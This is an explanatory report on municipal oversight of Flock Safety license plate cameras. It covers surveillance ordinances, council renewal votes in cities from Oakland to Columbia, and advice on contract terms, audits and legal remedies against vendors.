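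Many people on each side attended the final meeting in December, where 145 people spoke. The opponents included more than 40 organisations. In a coalition letter published by the ACLU of Northern California, opponents objected that the city was waiving competitive bidding even though Axon, Motorola and Genetec sold similar systems. Among supporters, the Oakland branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, urged the city to fund the cameras because "our community cannot afford to lose any momentum on public safety", according to Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025). Stephanie Tran, president of the Chinatown Chamber of Commerce, supported the police's use policy because of its privacy protections. The police had 509 officers, and a study released by the council had recommended 877.

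The evidence that the plate readers worked was weaker than the support for them. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the council that plate reader data had led to 98 arrests since July 2024. The Bay Area Council, a business group, wrote that the system was responsible for 10 percent of arrests. If 98 arrests were 10 percent of the total, Oakland's police force would have made fewer than two arrests a day. The two figures must cover different periods or count different things, so council members needed to know what each one measured before they could use either. Urquiza also cited a fall in homicides and carjackings as a sign of deterrence, but gave no comparison that could separate the cameras' effect from other causes.

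The conditions that the council added may explain the result better than the account in Flock's guide for police, which credits officials who talked about oversight and showed the council live audit logs. Rowena Brown voted no in committee, then proposed amendments with Charlene Wang and voted yes. Janani Ramachandran, who called herself a sceptic of Flock, also cited the safeguards, but added that "we really need this".

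Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists the main conditions. The city may not share data with immigration authorities, or for other states' investigations of reproductive or gender-affirming care. New data sharing needs "two-key" approval. The city must also invite competing proposals within 18 months, which partly addresses the complaint about bidding. Piedmont Exedra reports five independent audits over the two years, but Particle News reports quarterly audits, which would make eight.

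The commission's opposition did not stop the contract, but it probably helped produce these terms. Oakland had reached a similar compromise on plate readers before. LeRonne Armstrong, then the police chief, called that compromise "essential" and the resulting agreement "balanced", according to the City of Oakland's *Sheng Thao works with Chief, Privacy Commission, and Council*.

The following June, the commission voted 5–0 that the plate readers' benefits outweighed their costs and that civil liberties "are safeguarded". This was less of a reversal than it seems, because the commission was reviewing a year of existing use rather than a proposal to add cameras and private video, and some commissioners had resigned around the time of the December vote. The draft minutes, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's July agenda, suggest that an annual review can get little attention. The commission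 approved six annual reports that evening, each with a similar favourable finding, and the minutes record no discussion of four of them. The same agenda included allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had accessed the city's Flock data in violation of state law.

Outsiders have done much of the enforcement. Brian Hofer, a former chair of the commission, and his group Secure Justice sued Oakland in November 2025. They allege that at least six federal agencies had access to the city's license plate data, although the city had said only its police department would. If they are right, the yearly reviews failed to prevent the kind of sharing that residents had feared.

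### Berkeley and the combined system

Berkeley's ordinance also requires the council to approve an acquisition report and a use policy before the city acquires or uses new surveillance technology. In March 2026 the police brought the council several requests at once. These included renewing the city's plate readers for up to $660,000 over four years and buying Flock's Nova investigative software for $75,000 in state grant money, according to the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026).

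Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, which oversees the city's police, objected to reviewing surveillance programmes one by one. Its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) includes a letter on what it calls the "cumulative architecture". The city was considering 16 fixed cameras, video from private cameras, and drones, all on the Flock platform that already ran its plate readers. The combined system could identify a car by its plate, show video of the surrounding streets and send a drone to follow the car. The board knew of no assessment of this combined system.

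When a city reviews each surveillance product separately, it can miss a large part of their combined effect on privacy. A plate reader shows that a car passed a corner, a fixed camera may show who got out, and a drone can follow that person to a front door. Each report could fairly describe a limited intrusion, and a council could approve all of them without considering whether it wanted police to be able to combine the tools in this way. The board acknowledged that a single vendor would probably bring operational benefits, but warned that an outage or a wrong setting could affect every programme and that the city would have less bargaining power once police depended on the platform.

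The board disputed Flock's assurances with a list of incidents from other cities, including Mountain View. The list is useful as a warning but doesn't show how often such failures occur. The board's local evidence was more persuasive because it showed that the risk was real in Berkeley. In July 2025 a Berkeley police audit found that outside agencies had searched the city's plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", although the search terms alone don't show what the agencies did with the results.

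The board had also received the proposed Flock contract less than 27 hours before the meeting where members discussed it. They found important terms that the police's acquisition reports had not disclosed. One term let Flock upgrade its platform without the city's consent, so the functions the council had reviewed could change. The board asked the council to delay the vote, seek nine amendments, and commission an assessment of the whole system. In a separate letter on drones, it recognised that technology could help the police but called some of the new uses "still statistically unproven".

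In a supplement published by the City of Berkeley, a council member proposed more frequent reports, quarterly during installation and monthly for the first six months of use. The council would then see results while it could still change course, although the monthly reports would add to the department's paperwork.

In May the council adopted use policies for the drones, fixed cameras and private video, but did not sign the full Flock agreement. It extended its use of the plate readers while the city invited proposals from other vendors, according to Citizen Portal's *Berkeley adopts surveillance use policies, delays full Flock contract* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the meeting. The board's detailed objections to the contract may have had more effect than a simple recommendation to reject the technology would have.

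Berkeley's process has also failed in more ordinary ways. In November 2025, the police's annual report on seven surveillance technologies reached the council's agenda without input from the Berkeley Police Accountability Board or notice to it, according to the board's *Letter re Annual Surveillance Technology Report* (2025). The board's only remedy was to write to the council.

### Councils without the power to decide

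In New Bedford, Massachusetts, police chief Jason Thody controls the city's 20 Flock cameras. He suspended their use in 2026 after an officer was accused of tracking her former partner with them. The city council then voted unanimously to ask for the cameras to be removed or covered until the city had rules for them, GBH reports. The council could not order this because the chief answers to the mayor.

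The cameras were already off, but a chief who can suspend a system can also restart it. The council can limit that power by passing an ordinance that regulates or bans plate readers. The mayor's office was instead considering police regulations, which would probably be quicker to write and easier for a later chief to relax. Council member Brian Gomes voted for the request, although he did not want to "throw the tools away", and said he had only recently learned how often officers could misuse them. An ordinance would have given him an impact report before the cameras were installed.

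St. Paul's council president, Rebecca Noecker, similarly said in August that the city had made its deal with Flock without notifying council members, and that she still had not seen the contract. She had proposed a nonbinding resolution against the cameras, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026). The mayor and the police chief then announced that the cameras would be removed. Public pressure led to the removal, but the people who had made the deal also decided when to end it.

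### Whether ordinances change what cities buy

No published study appears to compare purchases in cities with and without surveillance ordinances while controlling for other differences. Such a comparison would be difficult because cities that pass these laws are likely to have had more sceptical councils already. The available studies mostly examine how the laws work. Young, Katell and Krafft's *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), which uses Seattle as its main case, found that city employees sometimes failed to recognise that a technology under review relied on algorithms. An impact report by such an employee would probably leave out the error rates that a council needs.

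Advisory boards' recommendations do not reliably predict the final vote. San Diego's council approved a plan for streetlight cameras and plate readers in 2023 over its board's opposition, and Oakland's council later did the same with its Flock contract. In Oxford, Ohio, the Police Community Relations Review Commission recommended keeping Flock with more safeguards, but the council ended the contract in August 2026, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). These cases are too few to estimate how much influence boards have, but they show that elected members treat the advice as one consideration among several.

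Police object that the reviews delay tools they need. Their strongest argument is that a crime may happen while a review is pending. A council can't easily dismiss this, since nobody will know which cases a missing camera would have solved. When a Cleveland council committee first voted against extending the city's Flock contract, police officials warned that losing the system would be "crippling" to investigations (Axios' *Council committee declines to renew Flock contract* (2026)).

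Oakland's timetable suggests that a renewal need not interrupt service. The commission voted in October, the council approved the contract in December, and the old contract ran until February. Oakland's ordinance lets a proposal go to the council if the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days. Surveillance ordinances also commonly allow emergency use with a report afterwards. A city buying new technology has no existing service to rely on during the review. It could shorten the wait by starting the review when police first ask for a demonstration instead of when they have chosen a vendor.

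The burden on staff and volunteers is a more serious problem. In July 2026, Oakland's police asked a council committee to accept the annual reports on eight technologies and decide whether to keep each one, all in a single resolution (City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology 2025 Annual Reports*). The eight included a thermal camera system and a citywide network of license plate readers. A council with limited time would do better to review the plate readers thoroughly every year and the least intrusive tools every three or four years.

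### The renewals of 2025 and 2026

Most cities that voted on Flock in 2026 had no surveillance ordinance to structure the debate, and they reached different decisions.

| City | Decision in 2026 | Terms or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | Renewed in July, 9–6 | Six months; outside agencies need a warrant |
| Oklahoma City | Renewed in August, 5–3 | One year; first contract limits on data use |
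| Carrollton, Texas | Renewed in September | Three years |
| Oxford, Ohio | Ended in August | Council rejected added safeguards as insufficient |
| Columbia, Missouri | Declined in November, 5–2 | City will look for alternatives |

Oklahoma City's council heard the most detailed case for keeping the cameras. Police chief Ron Bacy said they had helped recover 1,280 vehicles, find 210 missing people and investigate 60 murders, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback* (2026). Council member Todd Stone added that camera technology had helped recover his own stolen car. Jarrett Freeman, a resident, asked how police had solved such cases before 2023. The chief's totals lacked that comparison, though police could fairly reply that they had not solved every such case before then.

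Members also knew that an officer in their own police department had used the database for personal reasons over five months and received a three-day suspension. The Black Wall Street Times' *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns* (2026) reports that an internal audit found a sergeant's personal use, while council member JoBeth Hamon said a five-month case was discovered only because a resident complained. If these were the same case, members needed to know which account was right before relying on the department's promise of manual audits every 30 days.

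Bacy offered changes before the vote. The department would keep plate records for seven days instead of 30 and turn off automatic national sharing, and a contract amendment gave the city, not Flock, the sole power to share its data with federal agencies. He said the shorter period would not limit investigations, which would mean the extra 23 days of records on every passing driver had been of no use. But investigators in Providence searched 30 days of records after the Brown University shooting, so a shorter period may sometimes hinder an investigation. The council could have asked how often Oklahoma City's detectives had needed records more than a week old.

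Freeman argued that the new limits were merely "Flock's own settings", according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*. This objection matters most for limits that the police can reverse on their own, since a limit in the contract is harder to undo. The ACLU of Oklahoma called the changes "good first steps" that still needed oversight. Bacy confirmed to Hamon that police could view data from more than 100 private cameras in addition to the city's 90, although he was not sure what the private cameras did.

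The previous contract had ended on June 30, seven weeks before the vote, and an earlier Oklahoma City Free Press report, *City to vote on sweeping 'guardrails' for Flock cameras*, raised the possibility that it had renewed automatically. Members were therefore debating a system that was still running, though they had not clearly decided to continue it.

Cleveland's council faced a similar deadline, with its $250,000 contract due to expire on June 29. Three of the four safety committee members present voted no in June. In July the council approved an extension after cutting it from a year to six months, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). By then the city had shut off outside agencies' access after reports of immigration-related searches, and the ordinance required a warrant for any such access.

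In Cleveland, most East Side members voted yes and most West Side members voted no, although all had heard the same presentations. Michael Polensek, who represents the Collinwood neighbourhood, said he never wanted to tell a bereaved family that police couldn't track the killer. Tanmay Shah, from the West Side, rejected the idea that protecting immigrants would come at the expense of Black residents. Stephanie Howse-Jones, the only East Side member to vote no, wanted the city to invest in preventing crime. Better evidence of the cameras' effect would have helped all three, but it would not have settled how to weigh safety against the risk to immigrants.

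Carrollton's council heard objections about surveillance, transparency and cost but still renewed the contract for its 82 cameras (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*). Its three-year term gives police more certainty than Cleveland's six months, but leaves the council fewer chances to act on what it learns.

Columbia's council had voted on police surveillance technology twice before it decided to leave Flock in November 2026. In 2022 it rejected Fusus, software that connects camera feeds, by 4–3 after almost four hours of comment (KBIA, 2022). Two years later it approved Flock by 5–2 after eight public input meetings, so the public knew about the purchase in advance (City of Columbia, *Flock Safety Cameras*). The contract runs until March 2027, which left police about four months to prepare after the council decided to leave (Alarcon,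 2026, *Columbia City Council to hold public hearing on Flock cameras*). Within days of that decision, the council voted to look for alternatives (KBIA, 2026, *City Council approves motion to identify alternatives to Flock cameras*).

Councils often left Flock because of the company's conduct or the number of people who could see the data. In Oxford, 2,215 departments had access. The commission's safeguards would have limited access to agencies in surrounding counties, but the council member who proposed ending the contract, identified by WYSU as Snavely, thought even those agencies would receive "a lot of data". In Columbia Heights, Minnesota, council member Connie Buesgens called the cameras a "great tool" but had lost trust in the company, and the council voted unanimously not to renew the contract (Northeaster's *Heights cancels contract with Flock*). Maries County, Missouri, ended its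 contract after a company representative failed to appear at a public meeting (KBIA's *Maries County discontinues Flock camera usage on Monday*, 2026).

Police figures on arrests and recovered cars therefore don't seem to explain why some cities stayed with the vendor and others left. Members in both groups said the cameras were useful. They disagreed more about whether new limits could make the vendor and other police departments trustworthy. Local politics and crime levels probably mattered too, and the press mostly covers contested votes, so these cases can't show which factor was decisive. The council in Jefferson City, Missouri, about 30 miles from Columbia, renewed its agreement for 21 cameras in August with only one member opposed (Kaminski (2026), in *Jefferson City Council renews Flock agreement amid nationwide debate over its use*).

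Neither keeping nor dropping plate readers is right for every city. A city with a lot of car theft could reasonably keep them for a modest reduction in theft, provided it can enforce limits on sharing the data. A suburb with little theft might reasonably decide that enforcing those limits isn't worth the effort. Flock's spokesperson said in late 2025 that cancellations were a small percentage of the 800 contracts it had signed that year (Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025)). Most customers stay, but many haven't yet faced a renewal vote.

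Leaving Flock also doesn't necessarily mean giving up plate readers. In San Marcos, Texas, the contract lapsed after a tied vote, and council members said they would explore other systems, starting with those the city already used for parking enforcement, according to The Austin Chronicle. In Wylie, Texas, where the council also declined to renew, members wanted clear disclosure of who had been searched, when, and by which officer (KERA News' *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked'* (2026)). Council members can ask the next vendor for the same disclosure before they see its demonstration.

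## Contract terms, audits and legal remedies

What a vendor tells a council binds the vendor only if it is written into the contract. Most commercial contracts have an entire-agreement clause, under which the written text replaces everything the two sides said earlier. Eugene, Oregon, accepted one in March 2025 in a two-year contract with Flock for 57 plate readers. The clause replaces "all prior communications, representations, or agreements, either oral or written". Under the unsigned version of Flock's *Master Services Agreement* put to Dunwoody's council in April 2026, the city also agrees that its purchase does not depend on Flock's comments about future features.

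These clauses have a fair purpose, which is to prevent a salesperson's careless remark from committing a company to build something, or a police chief's email from committing a city to buy it. But they also mean that a city may have no right to a function it has seen working.

### Getting the demonstration into the contract

Eugene's contract with Flock describes solar-powered plate readers with machine learning software and "real-time alerts for unlimited users". A city might sign a contract with the same description after watching a salesperson find a van by typing "white van with a ladder on the roof". If that search later fails, the city will struggle to show a breach, because Flock never promised it in writing.

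The city can avoid this with an annex that lists the software version and each function it saw demonstrated, along with the conditions in which each function must work and how often it must succeed. The city can also attach what the vendor has already written. Fort Bend County's *Agreement for Flock Safety Platform* (2024) makes Flock's quote, sole-source letter and standard terms part of the contract as exhibits. A sole-source letter is worth attaching because the vendor uses it to explain what its competitors can't do.

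The annex also has to take precedence over the vendor's standard terms. In Dunwoody's agreement, Flock provides its services "as is" and makes no warranty about results, which could cancel a promise made elsewhere in the paperwork. Eugene ranked the product description above Flock's standard terms. Dunwoody's agreement gives priority to any "Special Terms" on an order form, so a city with similar wording could list the demonstrated functions there.

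Other terms answer failures that cities have already experienced.

| Term | Failure it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | A product works in a demonstration but not on the city's own equipment | City of Eugene may "perform tests to determine whether they conform to the contract requirements" |
| Payment tied to performance | A city pays in full for a product that misses its target | New York gets a credit when ShotSpotter misses its detection target too often |
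| Approval of new uses | Flock compiled traffic statistics without Sheboygan's knowledge | Dunwoody's agreement bars "data aggregation without Customer's prior written consent" |
| Frozen terms | A vendor changes its online terms during a subscription | Dunwoody's agreement fixes them as they stood at signing |
| Limits on vendor access | Sales staff open a city's cameras for other police departments | None in Dunwoody's agreement that mentions demonstrations |
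| Limits on training | A vendor uses city data to develop its software | Dunwoody's city manager must consent in writing |
| Exportable logs | Nobody can trace who misused the system | Dunwoody may export search reasons, case numbers, user names and times |
| Removal | Cameras stay up after the contract ends | Flock must remove its equipment from Dunwoody within 60 days or lose it |

### Tests and payment

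Eugene can test its cameras, but the product description in its contract with Flock gives no figure for missed or misread plates, so the city has little to compare the results with. Flock could bill $171,000 at signing and another $171,000 in June 2025, so Eugene owed the full price of the two-year contract within about three months. The city may withhold payment for anything it disputes in good faith, but by June it would have had only a few weeks of results to support a dispute.

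A better contract would set a pass mark and let the city hold back part of the price until the cameras reach it. If Eugene had held back 20 percent of the first year's fee, it would have kept $34,200 until the cameras passed. The vendor could reasonably ask for a second attempt after repairs and a deadline for the test, so that the city can't avoid paying by never running it.

An acceptance test covers only the first weeks, so later payments should also depend on performance. New York's ShotSpotter credit is worth about 15 percent of a borough's quarterly bill. Dunwoody's agreement gives credits only for interruptions. If the service is down for five days, the city gets five free days at the end of the term, but it gets no credit for a camera that stays online and misreads a tenth of the plates.

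### Dunwoody's changing terms

In February 2026, Dunwoody's council was due to vote on the $15,000 contract for Flock's 911 software. A week before the meeting, Flock updated its online terms, deleting a sentence that promised not to sell customers' data. The company said the sentence was redundant and that it "cannot and does not sell Customer Data", according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026).

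Dunwoody Mayor Lynn Deutsch objected to a one-year subscription in which "the terms can change nine months in". The city's lawyers told her that some updates were normal and that a major change would allow the city to leave the contract. But Jill Dunn, the city's outside counsel, said leaving would probably require litigation. A lawsuit over a $15,000 contract would almost certainly cost more than the city could save.

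Flock's explanation may well be sincere, but a city that relies on a promise needs a copy the vendor can't change on its own. Eugene had the same promise in the terms attached to its signed contract, which the two sides can amend only in writing, so a change to Flock's website would not have removed the promise.

Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody Flock contract deferred again over security and legal concerns* (2026) reports that Dunn used the delay before the vote to work on a new master agreement. The new text restored the deleted promise, which should not have added to Flock's obligations if it was redundant. It also requires Flock to report a security breach within 72 hours. Council member John Heneghan said he knew of no other city that had pushed back so hard, according to ACPC.

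Van Pelt argues in *The Dunwoody Drone Deal* that the city won much less than it thought. The mayor or the city manager can amend the agreement without returning to the council. The order form for the 911 software also refers to Flock's website terms instead of the new agreement. Dunn told the council that the new agreement would take precedence. Its text supports her, because website terms can't change it without a signed amendment. But the city could have avoided the argument by crossing out the references before signing.

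The protection against new features is also incomplete. The city manager must approve any new Flock service, but a new function in an existing service may not count as one. Eugene's contract is looser and lets Flock make any update it considers useful, including for the "competitive strength" of its products. Everett has a replacement exhibit that records its drone system's move from version 2.0 to 3.0, so officials can compare the two. A stronger clause would require the vendor to describe new functions in writing and deliver them switched off. Only the council could then turn on those that collect or share more data.

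### Vendor access, training and penalties

According to Axios, Deutsch said that Dunwoody's previous agreement had allowed Flock to use the city's cameras for demonstrations. Despite her assurances about the new agreement, its text does not mention demonstrations. It limits Flock to using the city's data for "internal purposes", which would not normally include a sales call with another police department. But the same clause lets Flock use the data to "support and improve" its products, which van Pelt thinks could cover a demonstration. The agreement could have ruled out demonstrations with one sentence: "Flock's staff may open the city's cameras only to fix a fault that the city has reported."

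The limit on training has a similar weakness. The city manager can give consent by email, and signing an order form for a new product counts as consent to some uses of that product's data. A council could therefore approve training without realising it.

Buyers also need to check which data a broad permission covers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found a Flock contract that let the company keep data for five years and use it for "any purpose in Flock's sole discretion". Eugene's contract has almost the same phrase but applies it to Flock's own software and intellectual property, not to footage.

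Even a clear limit is weak if breaking it costs the vendor little. Dunwoody's agreement generally caps Flock's liability at what the city paid in the 12 months before a claim, so prepaying reduces what the city could recover later. The city pays the full $200,000 for its drone contract at signing, and Van Pelt calculates that the cap on that contract will fall to zero in the second year. This is probably too pessimistic, because the cap counts everything the city pays Flock, including for other products. The cap also doesn't apply when Flock has to cover other people's claims over a data breach it caused.

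A fixed sum for each violation avoids the problem of putting a price on lost privacy. Denver's contract extension with Flock set a penalty of $100,000 for each breach or improper release of data, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor extends Flock contract despite privacy concerns* (2025). The extension also limited searches to selected crimes and excluded federal agents, even those assigned to a Denver task force. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of harm, so a city should record how it chose the figure. A penalty is also enforceable only if the contract is in force. Have I Been Flocked argued that Denver's penalty was worthless because the city had no valid agreement, but city officials disputed this.

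### Verona's covered cameras

Verona, Wisconsin, had trouble getting its three Flock cameras taken down after its contract ended. Sabino (2026) reports that the city council voted to leave Flock in November 2025 and the contract lapsed in December, but the cameras stayed up. Flock told city employees not to remove them, and a Flock employee was unsure whether the company could disable them remotely, according to emails published in 404 Media's *Flock 'Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment'*. A Flock work order scheduled the cameras for maintenance instead of removal.

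Verona city workers covered the city's Flock cameras with black plastic bags. Mayor Luke Diaz said he was "100% certain that they were still working" after the contract ended. Flock attributed the confusion to the city's decision not to renew rather than cancel mid-contract, but a customer would reasonably expect the cameras to come down either way. Wisconsin Examiner's *Verona has waited months for Flock cameras to come down* reports that removal was due to begin in February.

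With Dunwoody's 60-day limit, Verona would have known when it could take the cameras down itself, though its wait might not have ended much sooner. Eugene's contract has no fixed deadline, only removal at a "commercially reasonable time" that both sides agree on. Neither contract requires Flock to stop recording on the last day. A city needs its contract to require this and to let it unplug or cover the cameras immediately.

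Dayton, Ohio, covered its cameras partly because police weren't sure whether they were still active, and the city didn't seem to know whether it could take them down (404 Media, *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*). In Plymouth, the police chief unplugged the cameras after waiting a month for a removal date (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). Flock then replaced one of them as "broken" without the police knowing (Feder, 2026, *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged*). A maintenance team may simply have seen a camera go offline, but a customer that has cancelled should no longer be on the team's list.

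A city's right to end a contract early matters as much as the removal date. Everett had 365 days to opt out of its drone contract without penalty. Eugene can end its contract for any reason it considers in the public interest, but the contract requires Flock to refund prepaid fees only if Flock commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. A city that has paid two years in advance may therefore be able to leave without being sure of a refund.

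### What logs and audits can reveal

Limits on access are useful only if someone can find out when a vendor or an officer breaks them. A search log records who looked for a car, when and for what stated reason. An event log records other activity in the city's account, including which camera feeds the vendor's staff opened. A list of sharing partners shows which agencies can search the city's data. Police administrators can usually see these records, and a council can ask for them. Residents can request them under state public-records law, although police may withhold details of active investigations.

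Even a city's list of data-sharing partners can reveal problems. In February, council member Tom Lambert asked why Dunwoody shared camera data with 1,864 agencies when only 492 shared data back. The recipients included a railway company, Alabama's revenue department and two entries labelled "do not use" and "delete". ACPC reports that records Hunyar obtained also showed police had given outside agencies access to the community centre's cameras, although the city's system marked that network "DO NOT SHARE".

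Individual searches are harder to judge because an officer can enter a vague reason or none. In October 2026 Tyler Murkerson sued Flock and Coweta County, Georgia, alleging that deputies had searched for his car for months while he was suing the sheriff. *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Murkerson wants to represent everyone whose vehicle Georgia police searched for without recording an investigative reason. A department has little evidence to justify a search with no recorded reason, although the missing reason doesn't prove the search was improper.

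Dunwoody's agreement requires Flock to offer a setting that blocks searches without a case number and a reason chosen from a menu. Officers can still enter false information, so auditors have to check the entries. If 3 percent of searches have false case numbers, a random sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The same sample would probably miss a single officer using the system to stalk someone. If 5 of the department's 10,000 searches were part of the stalking, the sample would have only about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. Auditors should also look for officers who repeatedly search for the same plate, especially when it has no connection to an open case.

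Dayton set aside $30,000 for an audit after learning of searches that broke its ban on immigration enforcement, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $417 for each of its 72 cameras, or 14 percent of the typical $3,000 annual fee per camera. Preventing misuse can cost less. Milwaukee police reduced the number of officers with access while revising their audits, the Wisconsin Examiner reports. Restricting access also leaves fewer searches to check.

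Ohio's attorney general, Andy Wilson, calls misuse rare and notes that police agencies' own audits uncovered the recent cases in his state (Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Flock Cameras* (2026)). The agencies deserve credit for finding those cases, but we can't tell from them how many others went undetected.

Some activity never appears in a log. A search record won't show that an officer read the result aloud to a federal agent, and Dunwoody's event log didn't show who was watching a sales call. Hunyar alleges that Flock employees also removed audit trails and login protections. An independent auditor should be able to check that allegation, because a well-designed system records changes to its own logging.

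Cities can also lose search records by waiting too long to audit them. Dunwoody's agreement requires Flock to keep search records only as long as the images, and Eugene keeps its images for 30 days. A city with both terms that audited once a year could find 11 months of search records missing unless it had exported them regularly. Dunwoody's agreement also requires Flock to mask case numbers and notes where necessary for public-records requests. Residents will therefore see less than an auditor, who should have the full records under a duty of confidentiality.

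### When a sales claim is false

If a vendor breaks a promise in the contract, the city can sue for breach of contract. If the promise isn't in the contract, the city has other options, but they are harder to use. The details vary by state.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What they usually have to prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission | The city | It reasonably relied on a false statement that was important to the purchase | The court undoes the contract and each side returns what it received |
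| Consumer protection law | Federal or state officials, and some buyers | The claim was misleading, often without proof of intent | A court order, and sometimes penalties or refunds |
| False claims law | A government or a whistleblower | The vendor knowingly or recklessly lied about something that mattered to payment | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |

Oshkosh's council withdrew its own approval, but once both sides have signed a contract, a city normally needs the vendor's consent, a termination clause or a court to get out of it. An entire-agreement clause doesn't always defeat a fraud claim. States differ, but a specific statement that the buyer did not rely on certain remarks is harder to overcome. Dunwoody's statement covers only future features, so the city would probably have a stronger claim if the vendor lied about an existing function. The vendor could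 still argue that relying on the lie was unreasonable if the police could have checked the function on their own screens, as they could in Oshkosh. A city can also lose the right to rescind the contract if it uses the product for too long after learning the truth, which is a problem for police who need time to find a replacement.

False claims laws apply to public money, so they can cover a purchase made with a federal grant. If a vendor lied to obtain $200,000, it could owe $600,000 plus penalties. A former salesperson with inside evidence could file the case and receive a share of the money recovered. But in 2016 the US Supreme Court held that if a government keeps paying after it knows of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter. A city that renews a contract after learning of a false claim may therefore weaken its own case.

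Consumer protection law is often easier to use because officials may not have to prove that anyone lied deliberately. The federal order against Evolv was based on misleading advertising, but it let only certain schools cancel their contracts. State attorneys general also use laws against unfair and deceptive practices in cases about AI, according to a review by the law firm Troutman (2026). Attorneys general can demand documents that a small city could not obtain alone.

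Several state attorneys general became involved in the dispute over plate readers in 2026. In August, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a review of Flock and similar systems (Arizona Attorney General's *Press Releases* (2026)). In October, South Carolina's attorney general gave Flock 30 days to explain how its cameras identify people and share information, according to WSOC TV's *SC lawmakers seek guardrails for AI after Flock Safety inquiry* (2026). An inquiry is not a finding that the company did anything wrong. In Ohio, Wilson called Flock one of the most valuable tools he had seen. He wants lawmakers to make misuse a crime, which would punish officers rather than the vendor.

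A state can also sue the city that bought the system. Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025) reports that California's attorney general sued El Cajon in October 2025 for allegedly sharing plate data with police in at least 26 other states. A city that relies on a vendor's assurance about sharing settings without checking them may therefore have to defend those settings itself.

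By late August 2026 Flock had faced 23 federal lawsuits, and many other suits named only cities, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in one northern California case lists Daniel Javorsky and nine other plaintiffs. Gibbs Mura's announcement of a class action in the state, *Flock License Plate Cameras Face Class Action Lawsuit*, argues that the company threatens Californians' privacy by storing information about innocent people. Drivers who win such a case could change what Flock is allowed to collect, but their win would not refund a city for a product that failed to match its demonstration.

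To recover that money, a city first has to prove what the vendor told it. Utah's auditor could compare Banjo's product with its sales claims partly because Lehi had a video of the council presentation. Private briefings and demonstrations at police headquarters often leave no such record. Police can record these sessions, then send the vendor a list of the functions they saw and ask for written corrections before anyone drafts the contract. The corrected list can become the annex. If the vendor refuses to confirm the list, the city has a reason to ask for another demonstration.
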